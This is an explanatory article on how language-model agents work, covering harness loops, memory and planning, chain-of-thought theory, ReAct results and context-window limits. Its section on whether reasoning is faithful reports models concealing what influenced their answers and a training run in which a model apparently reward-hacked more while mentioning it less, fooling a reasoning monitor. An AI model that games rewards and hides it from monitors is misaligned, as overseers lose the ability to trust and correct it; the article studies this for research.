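# Memory, planning and action in language-model agents, and how chain-of-thought reasoning supports them

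## What a language-model agent is made of

A language-model agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by repeatedly calling a language model. On each call, the program gives the model the goal and the current state of the work. The model writes what to do next, and the program does it and includes the result in the next call. Such agents write and repair software, operate desktop applications and search the web, and some control robots.

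### The model and the harness

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that the software first turns the input text (the prompt) into a sequence of integers that stand for tokens. The model then produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns these back into text. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that one call to the model can use, including both input and output.

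A language model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next, which is why *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023) calls such models stateless. If a fact from the third call matters at the hundredth, another program has to include it in the hundredth call's input.

A bare model can only produce text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names an operation and supplies its arguments. Codex, for instance, gives its model a tool named "shell", whose arguments include a command, a working directory and a time limit. Other software then runs the command.

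That other software is the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. The documentation of Anthropic's coding agent, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), likewise describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the agent's state is stored and when a run may stop. In machine learning, the word also has an older sense, a suite of software for running evaluations. That kind of harness wraps a whole agent to test it, rather than wrapping a model so that it can act.

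### The loop

In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of tools, a note on file permissions, the name of the current directory and the user's request. The model replies with reasoning and a tool call, in this case a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the reasoning, the call and the output to the prompt, and calls the model again. It repeats this process until the model replies with a message to the user and no tool call, then returns control to the user.

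In symbols, one pass round the loop looks like this:

```
cₜ        =  build(g, mₜ, pₜ, oₜ)
(rₜ, aₜ)  ~  π( · | cₜ)
oₜ₊₁      =  env(sₜ, aₜ)
Mₜ₊₁      =  update(Mₜ, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)
```

In the first line, the harness builds a context *c* from the goal *g*, a selection *m* of the agent's stored records *M*, the current plan *p* and the latest observation *o*. In the second, the model π samples reasoning *r* and an action *a*. The reasoning is the chain of thought, intermediate text that the model writes before the action. Because the model samples, the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. The third line is the environment's response, which depends on the action and on the environment's own state *s*. The agent sees *s* only through observations, and *s* can change even when the agent does nothing. Finally, the harness updates the records. The plan is text that the model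 wrote on an earlier pass, and if the model revises it while reasoning, the new version replaces the old one.

For a short job such as the README diagram, *M* is the transcript so far, the harness selects all of it, and updating means appending to the end. Selection begins to matter when the records no longer fit in the context window.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) finds this loop, the core design of Codex, in the vast majority of popular agents, including Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) runs it on a robot. The robot's model can issue only one tool call per pass because the consequences of a physical action are hard to predict, while many coding agents execute several calls at once. The mainstream harnesses that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes also check after each result whether the context has grown too long and needs condensing.

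Agents differ in when they stop the loop. Barbaste and colleagues found a default limit of 100 turns in Gemini CLI, 90 iterations in an agent named Hermes, and no limit in two others. Such counts need careful comparison because "turn" has two meanings. Bolin uses it for everything from the user's message to the final reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls, while the robot study counts each pass through the loop as a turn.

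### A travel claim

The loop may have to handle much more in a longer task. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks by XLANG Lab and collaborators, includes one in which the agent must file a researcher's expense claim through a web-based system. The claim covers registration, flights and hotel for a trip on which the researcher attended NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and gave a talk at Stanford.

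At the start, a guideline on overseas travel is open in a word processor, and the mail, bank and expense applications are open in browser tabs. The agent has to read the guideline first, because it can't guess the account code for each kind of expense (10120 for conference airfare, 10148 for subsistence) or the rules for attachments. It then reads the receipts and e-tickets in the inbox. The receipt for four nights in Menlo Park lists $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 in service fees, $247.38 in taxes and a total of $2,353.99. The agent has to pick out the total and find the matching charge in the bank account. The form also requires an employee number and a cost centre, which aren't in the request or any email, so the agent has to look them up in an expense report that the researcher submitted earlier.

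While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes the claim, so the agent has to revise its plan and revisit earlier decisions. There is also an inconsistency that the agent cannot resolve from the documents alone, so it should stop and ask the user. (The benchmark includes a simulated user, a program that answers such questions from a fixed set of facts.) The agent can then complete the form, attach the supporting documents, review everything and submit the claim.

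### Memory, planning and execution

Surveys divide an agent by function. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao et al., 2023) names three components: memory, planning and execution. What the agent perceives goes into short-term memory, which the survey equates with the context window. Long-term memory is external storage, such as a database that the agent can search. The planning component uses what is in memory to produce a plan, in ordinary language or as program code. It typically drafts several candidates and selects one, and it can refine the plan when results come in. The execution component carries out the plan with an external tool or with the model itself, which can, for example, summarise a receipt. The outcome is a new observation, which starts the cycle again.

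In *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) divide an agent into four modules: profile, memory, planning and what they call "action". The profile module sets the model's role. In their diagram, it influences memory and planning, and all three influence action.

| Part | Takes in | Gives out | In the travel claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile (role) | A description of who the agent is and whom it serves | Standing text in the prompt | The agent acts for the claimant, within certain limits |
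| Memory | Observations, reasoning, results of actions | The records that matter for the present step | Account codes, receipt totals, the employee number |
| Planning | The goal, records from memory, feedback | Steps to take, in words or code | Read the guideline, collect receipts, check the bank, fill in the form |
| Execution (action) | The next step | An operation on the environment | A click, an entry in a field, an upload |

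Wang and colleagues found three ways of writing a profile. A designer can write it by hand ("you are an outgoing person"), which gives full control but becomes laborious when a simulation needs hundreds of agents. A language model can generate many profiles from a few seed examples, but with some inconsistency. The designer can also take profiles from data about real people. One study gave the model GPT-3 the race, age, gender and state of residence of participants in the American National Election Studies and compared its answers with theirs.

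These examples suggest why one of the two surveys gives the profile its own module. In a simulation of voters or villagers, agents differ mostly in their roles. An agent that files expenses needs much less of a profile, and the closest counterpart in Codex is a file of instructions with a message about permissions. Zhao and colleagues also include the profile but store it in long-term memory, so the surveys differ mainly in whether they treat it as a separate module.

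Sumers and colleagues use a more detailed vocabulary adapted from cognitive architectures, an older line of research on programs modelled on human thought. They divide long-term memory into episodic memory (what happened on earlier occasions), semantic memory (facts about the world and the agent itself) and procedural memory (how to do things). Procedural memory lies partly in the model's trained parameters and partly in the agent's code. Working memory holds whatever is active in the current decision. They define it as a store that outlasts a single model call and from which the harness composes each prompt. In a simple agent, this store is the same as the contents of the context window, and the term often refers only to those contents.

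"Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" divides an agent's actions into external and internal ones. External actions, which it calls grounding, affect the outside world. Internal actions affect only the agent's own memory: retrieval reads from long-term memory, reasoning works on what is already in working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. Opening an old expense report on the screen is grounding, and fetching the employee number from the agent's own notes an hour later is retrieval. These categories make it possible to compare very different agents. SayCan, a kitchen robot, chooses among 551 fixed skills and has no internal actions, whereas Voyager, which plays Minecraft, uses all four kinds of action and adds to its procedural memory by saving programs that worked.

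### Functions, not separate programs

None of these schemes requires a separate program for each part. Barbaste and colleagues sort the code of their eleven agents into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, the coordination of several agents, and extensions. Planning is not among them. In Codex, the model records its current plan with a tool named "update_plan", and the plan then stays in the prompt like any other tool call. Pi, another of the eleven, has no planner, which its developers document as a deliberate choice. In terms of the formula, planning happens inside *r*, and the harness only stores the text.

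Harnesses can still impose an order of work. The four agents from model developers (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe) all have a plan mode. In Mistral Vibe's version, the harness lets the model write its plan to a file but edit nothing else until the plan has been reviewed.

Coding agents are only part of the field, and separate planners exist. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes hierarchical designs in which one agent divides the goal into subtasks and others carry them out.

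### From weights to context to harness

The same review, from April 2026, traces how developers arrived at this division of labour. At first they tried to improve the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. To get a better agent, they needed a larger or better-trained model, and to correct a single outdated fact, they had to retrain or edit the model. They then turned to the context and found that worked examples, role descriptions and documents fetched at run time could change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Zhou and colleagues compare this to a shopping list, an example in the spirit of the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. The list lets shoppers recognise items instead of recalling them, without enlarging their memory. Similarly, a model that never learned the travel rules can apply them when they are in the prompt.

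A model's context is finite and disappears when the session ends. Early projects such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI therefore wrapped the model in a loop with a task queue, lasting memory and web access. Developers then put more and more of their effort into the harness, the software around the model. Each stage builds on the one before, and the model's weights still matter as much as before.

*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes what looks like the opposite trend. In older, "pipeline-based" agents, hand-written logic surrounds the model and constrains its output. The paper writes the action as *a* = *f*(π), where *f* is the pipeline and π is the model. In "model-native" agents, developers use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach the model when to plan and when to call a tool. The paper equates this kind of agent with the model itself, writing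 π(agent) ≡ π(model). It dates the change in planning to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 and the change in tool use to o3. In its view, memory has only begun to change in the same way.

The two accounts are compatible, because choosing the next step moved into the model while storage, execution and permissions moved into the harness. But the equation is too strong, since even a model with this training receives only the context that a harness has built and acts only through tools that a harness runs.

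It is harder to say how much of an agent's performance comes from the harness. Mini-SWE-Agent, whose harness is about 100 lines long, scores in the same range as agents a thousand times its size on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults, although the comparison mixes different models and dates. An experiment by Lin and colleagues, summarised by Barbaste and colleagues, suggests that the harness does matter. It started from a similarly bare agent, used software to improve the harness automatically, and then tested the changes component by component. The gain came from tools, control code around the model and long-term memory, not from a better system prompt on its own.

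## How written reasoning helps a model act

Writing out reasoning before an action helps a language model because the model's network can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work before each token, and a written token gives it a result to continue from. The reasoning changes nothing in the outside world, and every token of it takes time and money to produce.

### A fixed depth for every token

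Almost all language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention collects information from earlier positions in the text, and a further calculation transforms it for the next layer. Each pass through the stack produces one token. Designers fix the number of layers before training, so in a model with 60 layers, a chain of dependent calculations within one pass can be at most about 60 layers long, however hard the question is.

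A model can get around this limit by writing tokens. Each new token joins the input, so the bottom layer can use a result that the top layer produced on the previous pass. A model that writes *T* tokens runs *T* passes in sequence. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares a single pass to an electronic circuit, which a longer input makes wider but only writing tokens makes deeper.

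### What transformers can compute with and without a chain

Theorists make the limit exact by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates (AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY), each of which can take any number of inputs. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length *n*. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

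Many ordinary problems probably lie outside TC⁰. One is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. Another is simulating a finite-state machine, a device that moves among a fixed set of states as it reads its input. That these problems lie outside TC⁰ depends on standard conjectures that nobody has proved.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of tokens it may write before its answer.

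| Intermediate steps for an input of length *n* | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems solvable with memory of size log *n*; no concrete reasoning problem is known to benefit |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, and at most the "context-sensitive" languages, a much broader class |
| A power of *n* | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

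The general result behind the table covers any number of steps *t*(*n*):

```
TIME(t(n))  ⊆  CoT(t(n))  ⊆  SPACE(t(n) + log n)
               CoT(t(n))  ⊆  TIME*(t(n)² + n²)
```

CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with *t*(*n*) written steps. The left side of the first line means that a transformer can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing *t* tokens. The other two bounds limit, in terms of memory and time, what a transformer can do with those tokens. The asterisk marks a bound that ignores logarithmic factors. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

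The proofs concern an idealised transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the total length, just enough to represent positions in the text. The positive results also need three assumptions: each attention head divides its attention equally among the positions it selects, each position attends to earlier positions but not to itself, and the network uses a slightly more general form of normalisation than usual. The caps hold without these three assumptions.

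*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a different idealisation, in which every number is stored in a fixed number of bits and the model rounds after each operation. This is closer to real hardware and puts a tighter limit on what the model can compute. Without a chain, or with a chain whose length is only logarithmic in the input length, such a transformer stays inside AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the MAJORITY gates. It therefore cannot tell whether a long enough string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

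A transformer that writes *T* steps of reasoning can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve. The proof constructs a transformer in which each written token is the output of one gate. The model uses the token's position to determine which kind of gate comes next and where its two inputs are. Attention fetches those two values, and the rest of the network computes the new one. Li and colleagues allow different parameters for every input length, so the class of problems solvable in polynomially many steps is P/poly, which is larger than P.

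Both papers prove that suitable parameters exist. Neither proves that training will find them.

### A running balance

Suppose an account holds $500 and five transactions follow: −120, +45, −60, +200 and −75. A model that writes the balance after each one produces

```
500 → 380 → 425 → 365 → 565 → 490
```

Each step needs only the previous balance and one transaction, so the work per step stays the same however long the list is. A model that answers at once must compute 490 in a single pass. It can do this in principle because additions can be regrouped, which lets it compute the partial sums 380, −15 and +125 in parallel and then combine them. Adding a long list of whole numbers is in TC⁰. When Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a similar task, addition modulo 7, written steps still made it easier to learn, especially for long lists.

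The regrouping works because the order of additions makes no difference to the total. Now suppose that five accounts hold five balances, A to E, and that each instruction moves whole balances between accounts:

```
start                                A B C D E
swap accounts 1 and 2                B A C D E
move 2 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 2       B E A D C
swap accounts 1 and 4                D E A B C
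```

The order of the instructions now matters. A shallow shortcut still exists for three or four accounts, but no one has found one for five, and most theorists believe none exists. Li and colleagues found that transformers without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20% on this problem, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Transformers that wrote the arrangement after every instruction solved it well.

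Li and colleagues tested whether the chain helped only by giving the model more to learn from during training. They trained other transformers with the intermediate arrangements as additional target answers, but did not let them write the arrangements down and read them back. On the three tasks that theorists believe to be serial, the models with a written chain did much better than these, especially when they had few layers. On one of the tasks, repeated squaring modulo a prime number, a single layer was enough with a written chain.

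He and colleagues generalize this to all transformers, regardless of how they are trained. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. Replacing a finished chain with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler tokens or a repetition of the question, reduces the model's accuracy to this ceiling or below. In their experiments, small transformers learned a version of the five-item problem perfectly for sequences of 8 to 128 instructions. When He and colleagues erased the chains, accuracy dropped to chance, including after reinforcement learning. Chains with fewer steps than the sequence had instructions were not enough to solve the problem.

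### From worked examples to trained reasoning

Researchers were using written steps before they had this theory. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, each with its intermediate steps (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*). With eight such examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM set a new record on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. It beat the previous best systems, including a version of GPT-3 with additional training and a separate program to check its answers.

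A few months later, Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer. That alone raised scores on arithmetic and on puzzles such as tracking shuffled objects. The method uses two calls to the model:

```
r  ~  p( · | x, p₁)            p₁ = "Let's think step by step"
y  ~  p( · | x, p₁, r, p₂)     p₂ = "The answer is"
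```

In the first call, the model reads the question *x* and writes its reasoning *r*. In the second, it reads both and writes the answer *y*. *Igniting Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work from chain of thought to agents, discusses why simply telling a model to reason works. In one experiment it cites, models kept 80 to 90% of their performance when the worked examples contained invalid steps, although the relevance and order of the steps did matter. The survey concludes that the prompt makes a model reason but doesn't teach it how.

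Self-consistency samples many chains of reasoning from a model and takes the most common answer, and later methods search a tree of partial thoughts. Developers also began to train models on reasoning. STaR (2022) selected the chains that led a model to correct answers and trained the model on them.

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model writes long chains of thought on problems with checkable answers, and the training rewards chains that reach the correct answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made this approach standard. Users no longer have to ask for steps, and many models let them choose how much reasoning effort to use, so benchmarks such as OSWorld 2.0 can compare results at different settings. The limit on each single pass remains. As He and colleagues point out, training can change what a model writes in its chain, but it can't produce a model that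 stays accurate on a serial task without one.

An agent cannot do all its reasoning at the start, because it gets most of the information it needs only after its first action. Current agents such as Codex therefore also reason between tool calls, when they can use the results so far.

### Where written steps add little

Zhang and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting was less effective on tasks with only one simple step, such as matching or labelling the words in a sentence. The theory can explain this, because when one pass is enough, written steps add only delay, cost and text in the context window. An agent probably doesn't need to write out its reasoning before clicking a plainly visible "Submit" button.

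Written steps also do little to make up for missing facts. Zhang and colleagues note that a model without the relevant knowledge may invent facts, and later steps then build on them. In the travel claim, reasoning about account codes can't replace the guideline.

The survey's third condition, a model of at least about 20 billion parameters, is outdated. It applied to models without special training for reasoning. He et al. tested open reasoning models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters and found that they depended heavily on their chains of thought.

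### Thought, action and observation

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) proposed the pattern that most agents now follow. The name combines "reasoning" and "acting". They made a small change to the usual description of an agent, letting it choose from *A* ∪ *L* instead of only *A*, where *A* is the set of actions that affect the environment and *L* is the set of all texts. An element of *L*, called a thought, produces no observation and only extends the context for the next choice: *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought).

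On the travel claim from OSWorld 2.0, an agent of this kind might proceed as follows.

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Each expense needs an account code, so the travel guideline comes first. | Read the guideline | The code for each kind of expense |
| The next item is the hotel. The receipt should show the amount paid. | Open the receipt | Room, fees, taxes and a total of $2,353.99 |
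| The three items add up to the total, so the bank charge should be $2,353.99. | Look for that amount in the bank account | A matching charge |
| The employee number is not in the request or the emails. An earlier expense report should have it. | Open the earlier report | Employee number and cost centre |

The thoughts serve different purposes. The first puts the steps in order. The third picks one of four numbers and checks it by arithmetic, and the fourth uses common knowledge about where an employee number is likely to be. When the new email changes the claim, the agent can write down which entries the change affects before editing the form.

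In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the model, again PaLM with 540 billion parameters, learned the format from one to six examples in its prompt. On questions that needed facts, it wrote one thought before each action. In games and on shopping sites, where a run could take dozens of actions, the model decided when to write a thought. The format also lets a person who spots a mistaken thought redirect the agent by editing it during the run.

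### ReAct against acting or reasoning alone

Yao and colleagues compared the full cycle with two reduced versions. They made an acting-only agent by deleting the thoughts from the examples, and a reasoning-only model by deleting the actions and observations. They used four benchmarks in the study. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, and FEVER contains claims to confirm or refute. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores. In WebShop, the agent has to buy a product that fits a description.

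| Benchmark | Acting alone | Reasoning alone | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact answers (%) | 25.7 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| FEVER, accuracy (%) | 58.9 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld, success with the best of six prompts (%) | 45 | not tested | 71 |
| WebShop, success (%) | 30.1 | not tested | 40.0 |

Adding thoughts improved on acting alone in all four tasks, and by far the most in the two that involve long series of actions. In ALFWorld, even the worst of the six ReAct prompts (48%) beat the best acting-only prompt. The acting-only agent failed to split goals into smaller ones or lost track of where things were. In one game, it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one.

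On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than a model that reasoned without looking anything up. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs from each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone, and the model often repeated an earlier thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. The Wikipedia tool was deliberately weak, and could fetch the first five sentences of an article or find the next sentence containing a given word.

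The best results on both sets of questions came from combining the methods. On HotpotQA, one version started with ReAct and, if ReAct ran out of steps, switched to a majority vote over 21 reasoning-only chains. It reached 35.1%. All of these scores were far below those of the specialised systems of the time, which reached 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER. The methods were tested four years ago on a model without training in reasoning, so only the comparison between them is still of interest.

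Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, doubted that the thoughts explained ReAct's gain. They tested this in ALFWorld by changing one feature of the prompt's examples at a time. First they moved all the thoughts to the beginning, so that the agent reasoned once and then acted. The success rate rose for three of the four models, from 27.6% to 46.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 44.7% to 61.9% for GPT-3.5 Instruct, and from 23.3% to 43.3% for GPT-4. It fell from 56.6% to 50% for Claude Opus.

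Verma and colleagues then replaced the content of the thoughts with a stock phrase that contained nothing about the task. GPT-4 did better with the stock phrase than with real thoughts, and the performance of the two GPT-3.5 models changed little. A mismatch between the examples and the task hurt performance most. If the examples showed how to place one object and the agent had to place two, performance collapsed, even though the game's rules and most of the actions were the same. They conclude that the models were copying similar examples, not reasoning.

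The study's figures support this better for some models than for others. Claude Opus dropped from 56.6% to 30% with the stock phrase, which suggests that the text it replaced did matter for that model. Opus was also the strongest of the four models with ordinary ReAct prompts and the only one that did best with them. Plausibly, a model must be able to reason usefully before its thoughts can help it, and the weaker models of 2024 mostly imitated the format. The study is a good reason not to treat an early ReAct score as proof of planning. It is less informative about today's reasoning models, which write thoughts without needing worked examples.

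### Perception, memory and planning

According to Zhang and colleagues, written reasoning strengthens an agent's perception, memory and reasoning (which includes planning). The travel claim shows how these uses differ.

Written reasoning helps with perception by picking out the relevant part of a crowded observation. Once a thought has picked out the hotel total, for example, the model doesn't have to choose among the receipt's amounts again. Similarly, product pages in WebShop seldom describe items in the customer's words, and Yao and colleagues saw ReAct use its thoughts to connect the two, for instance when it judged whether a listed size would suit a "space-saving" bench.

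Written thoughts serve as memory because they stay in the context window. If an agent writes that it has checked the flight but not the hotel, it can read this later instead of working it out from a long series of clicks. Yao and colleagues tested how much the content of the thoughts matters, using a variant of ReAct in which thoughts could only describe the current state and what the agent still had to do. Its best success rate in ALFWorld was 53%, against 71% for unrestricted thoughts. The restricted agent often misjudged when it had finished a subgoal or what came next, and it couldn't reason about where an object was likely to be.

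Old reasoning can also hinder an agent. *One STEP at a time* (Nguyen and Shareghi, 2024) describes STEP, an agent with a planner that sets one subtask after another and an executor that writes a short rationale before each action. The executor sees its earlier actions and their results but not its earlier rationales, since those may have served a different subtask. STEP completed 12 of 18 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. This result is for the whole design, so it doesn't show how much leaving out the earlier rationales contributed.

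When planning, the model can write out the parts of a goal and revise them as results come in. Nguyen and Shareghi distinguish agents that plan from the start from agents that plan on the go. ReAct plans on the go, and Reflexion extends it with a written reflection after each attempt. An early plan may include steps that turn out to be impossible, and it may not allow for new information. An agent that planned the whole expense claim before opening the inbox, for example, would not have planned for the email that arrives halfway through.

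### Does the reasoning record what drives the action?

Written reasoning looks like an explanation, and people who supervise agents would like to use it as one. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it states the considerations that determined the answer or action. Reasoning can be useful without being faithful. In Yao and colleagues' sample, 14% of the correct answers from reasoning alone came with invented facts or steps, so in those cases the text led to the right answer without being a sound argument for it.

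In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer when the hint was present, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In most cases, then, the written reasoning would have misled a reader about why the model chose its answer.

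Other evidence shows that the content of a chain of thought does matter when a problem is hard. When He et al. erased the chains of open reasoning models on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the tokens in a chain lowered accuracy as much as erasing it, but shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy. When the researchers kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that beginning already contained the answer.

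The two findings are compatible. Following a hint takes almost no serial work, so a model can do it within a single pass and leave no sign of it in the text. A long calculation doesn't fit into one pass, so its intermediate results have to appear in the chain. The written reasoning therefore reveals more about work the model could not have done without it. If an agent adds up receipts in three currencies, a reviewer can probably find a wrong exchange rate in its reasoning. But if the agent picks an account code because an old report used the same one, it might just as easily cite the guideline as its reason.

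Even for hard problems, this is evidence about where the calculation takes place, not about honesty. The theorems of He and colleagues don't require a chain to be faithful or even readable to a human, so a model could in principle write its intermediate results in a private code.

Training can also make the reasoning less open. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts to score well without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%. Among the shortcuts the model took, the share it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

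Google's longer account, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives more detail. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to the frequency of words related to hacking. Over the same period, features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, so the model was talking about shortcuts less while apparently taking more of them. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the thoughts, such talk stayed about the same, which points to the penalty as the cause. At the end of the run with the penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading the reasoning would have caught many of them. But a monitor that relied on the reasoning would have recorded an improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

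Google gives this result as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Avoiding such penalties removes one cause of models leaving things out, but a model may also be able to shape its reasoning on request. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, as measured by the CoTControl benchmark. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

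## What the agent holds in its context window

The context window serves as the agent's working memory. Du compares it to the psychologist Alan Baddeley's account of human working memory, with the model as the "central executive" and the window as a buffer of limited size (*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, 2026). On a long task the window fills up, and the harness or the model has to select what to remove.

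### What fills the window

In the travel claim, the context window holds the standing instructions, the user's request and the tool descriptions for the whole run. It also holds a short plan, which changes occasionally. Each tool call adds the model's reasoning, the call itself and the result, which may be a whole guideline or a page of bank transactions.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded successful runs on three kinds of task, and the averages give a rough rate of context growth for each. The table below applies these rates to a run of 300 tool calls, assuming one call per round and 15,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions.

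| Kind of task | Tokens added per call | Total after 300 calls | 200,000-token window full after | 256,000-token window full after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 450 | 151,000 | not reached | not reached |
| Web research | 1,160 | 363,000 | 159 calls | 207 calls |
| Office work | 2,100 | 645,000 | 88 calls | 114 calls |

The harness has to act somewhat earlier, because the model's next output must also fit in the window. Both window sizes are in use. *CypherTurn* (2026) lists 200,000 tokens for GLM-5 and 256,000 for Kimi K2.5. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 have windows of about a million tokens, which none of these runs would fill.

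### Why a larger window is not enough

A long context is expensive because the model reads all of it again on every call. If the fixed text has *F* tokens and each call adds *d*, the model reads this many tokens over *n* calls:

```
total  =  n·F  +  d·n(n − 1)/2
```

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. For the office run above, the total is about 99 million tokens, although the transcript never exceeds 645,000. At Anthropic's June 2026 launch price for Claude Fable 5, $10 per million input tokens, the input alone would cost almost $1,000. Caching reduces this cost by letting the provider reuse its calculations for the unchanged beginning of a prompt. CodingFleet's *claude fable 5 complete review* lists a 90% discount on cached input, which would bring the cost to a little over $100. But when a harness edits or removes old text, the cache no longer matches from that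 point on.

Models also use long inputs less well than short ones. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) showed that models recalled information from the middle of a long input less reliably than from the beginning or end. Later work found that longer inputs reduce performance even when the model has all the relevant information, an effect known as context rot. *Slipstream* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found accuracy drops of 13.9% to 85%.

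Current models can largely find a stated fact in a long context. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, gave models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 inputs of 512,000 tokens and found recall close to perfect. The same models did much worse when the answer depended on a long series of changes. In one task, the input described swaps among cups on 100 tables, and the model had to give the final positions of three balls on one table. Several leading models did about as well as random guessing, or worse. Yen and colleagues used medium reasoning effort and told the models not to rely on code, so the scores probably understate what an agent with tools can do. For example, an agent that has edited a file forty times can open the file instead of reconstructing it from the edits.

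The input length at which performance suffers varies between tasks. On GraphWalks, which requires following links through a large network, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 with inputs of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, according to Anthropic's system card, as reported by Agentpedia. Opus 4.8's score fell from 85.9 to 68.1. *GraphNIAH* (2026) found a milder decline for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 71% at 200,000 tokens to 60% at 922,000, and none for GPT-5.6 Luna, which stayed around 40%. Neither of these two models' changes was statistically significant.

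A long history can also cause an agent to stop too early. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models on web research. Long before their windows were full, the models often gave up or submitted a wrong answer while expressing doubt about it. On BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended this way, and telling the model to keep searching reduced the share only to 57.8%. Such endings became more common as failed attempts accumulated in the context, which suggests that removing old material can help even when there is room for it.

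### Dropping old tool results

The simplest remedy is to delete old tool results and leave the rest of the transcript in place. In one version tested by Xia and colleagues, the harness keeps the latest three rounds in full and removes the results of all earlier calls. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a digest of the company's guidance, calls deleting tool results the lightest form of compaction.

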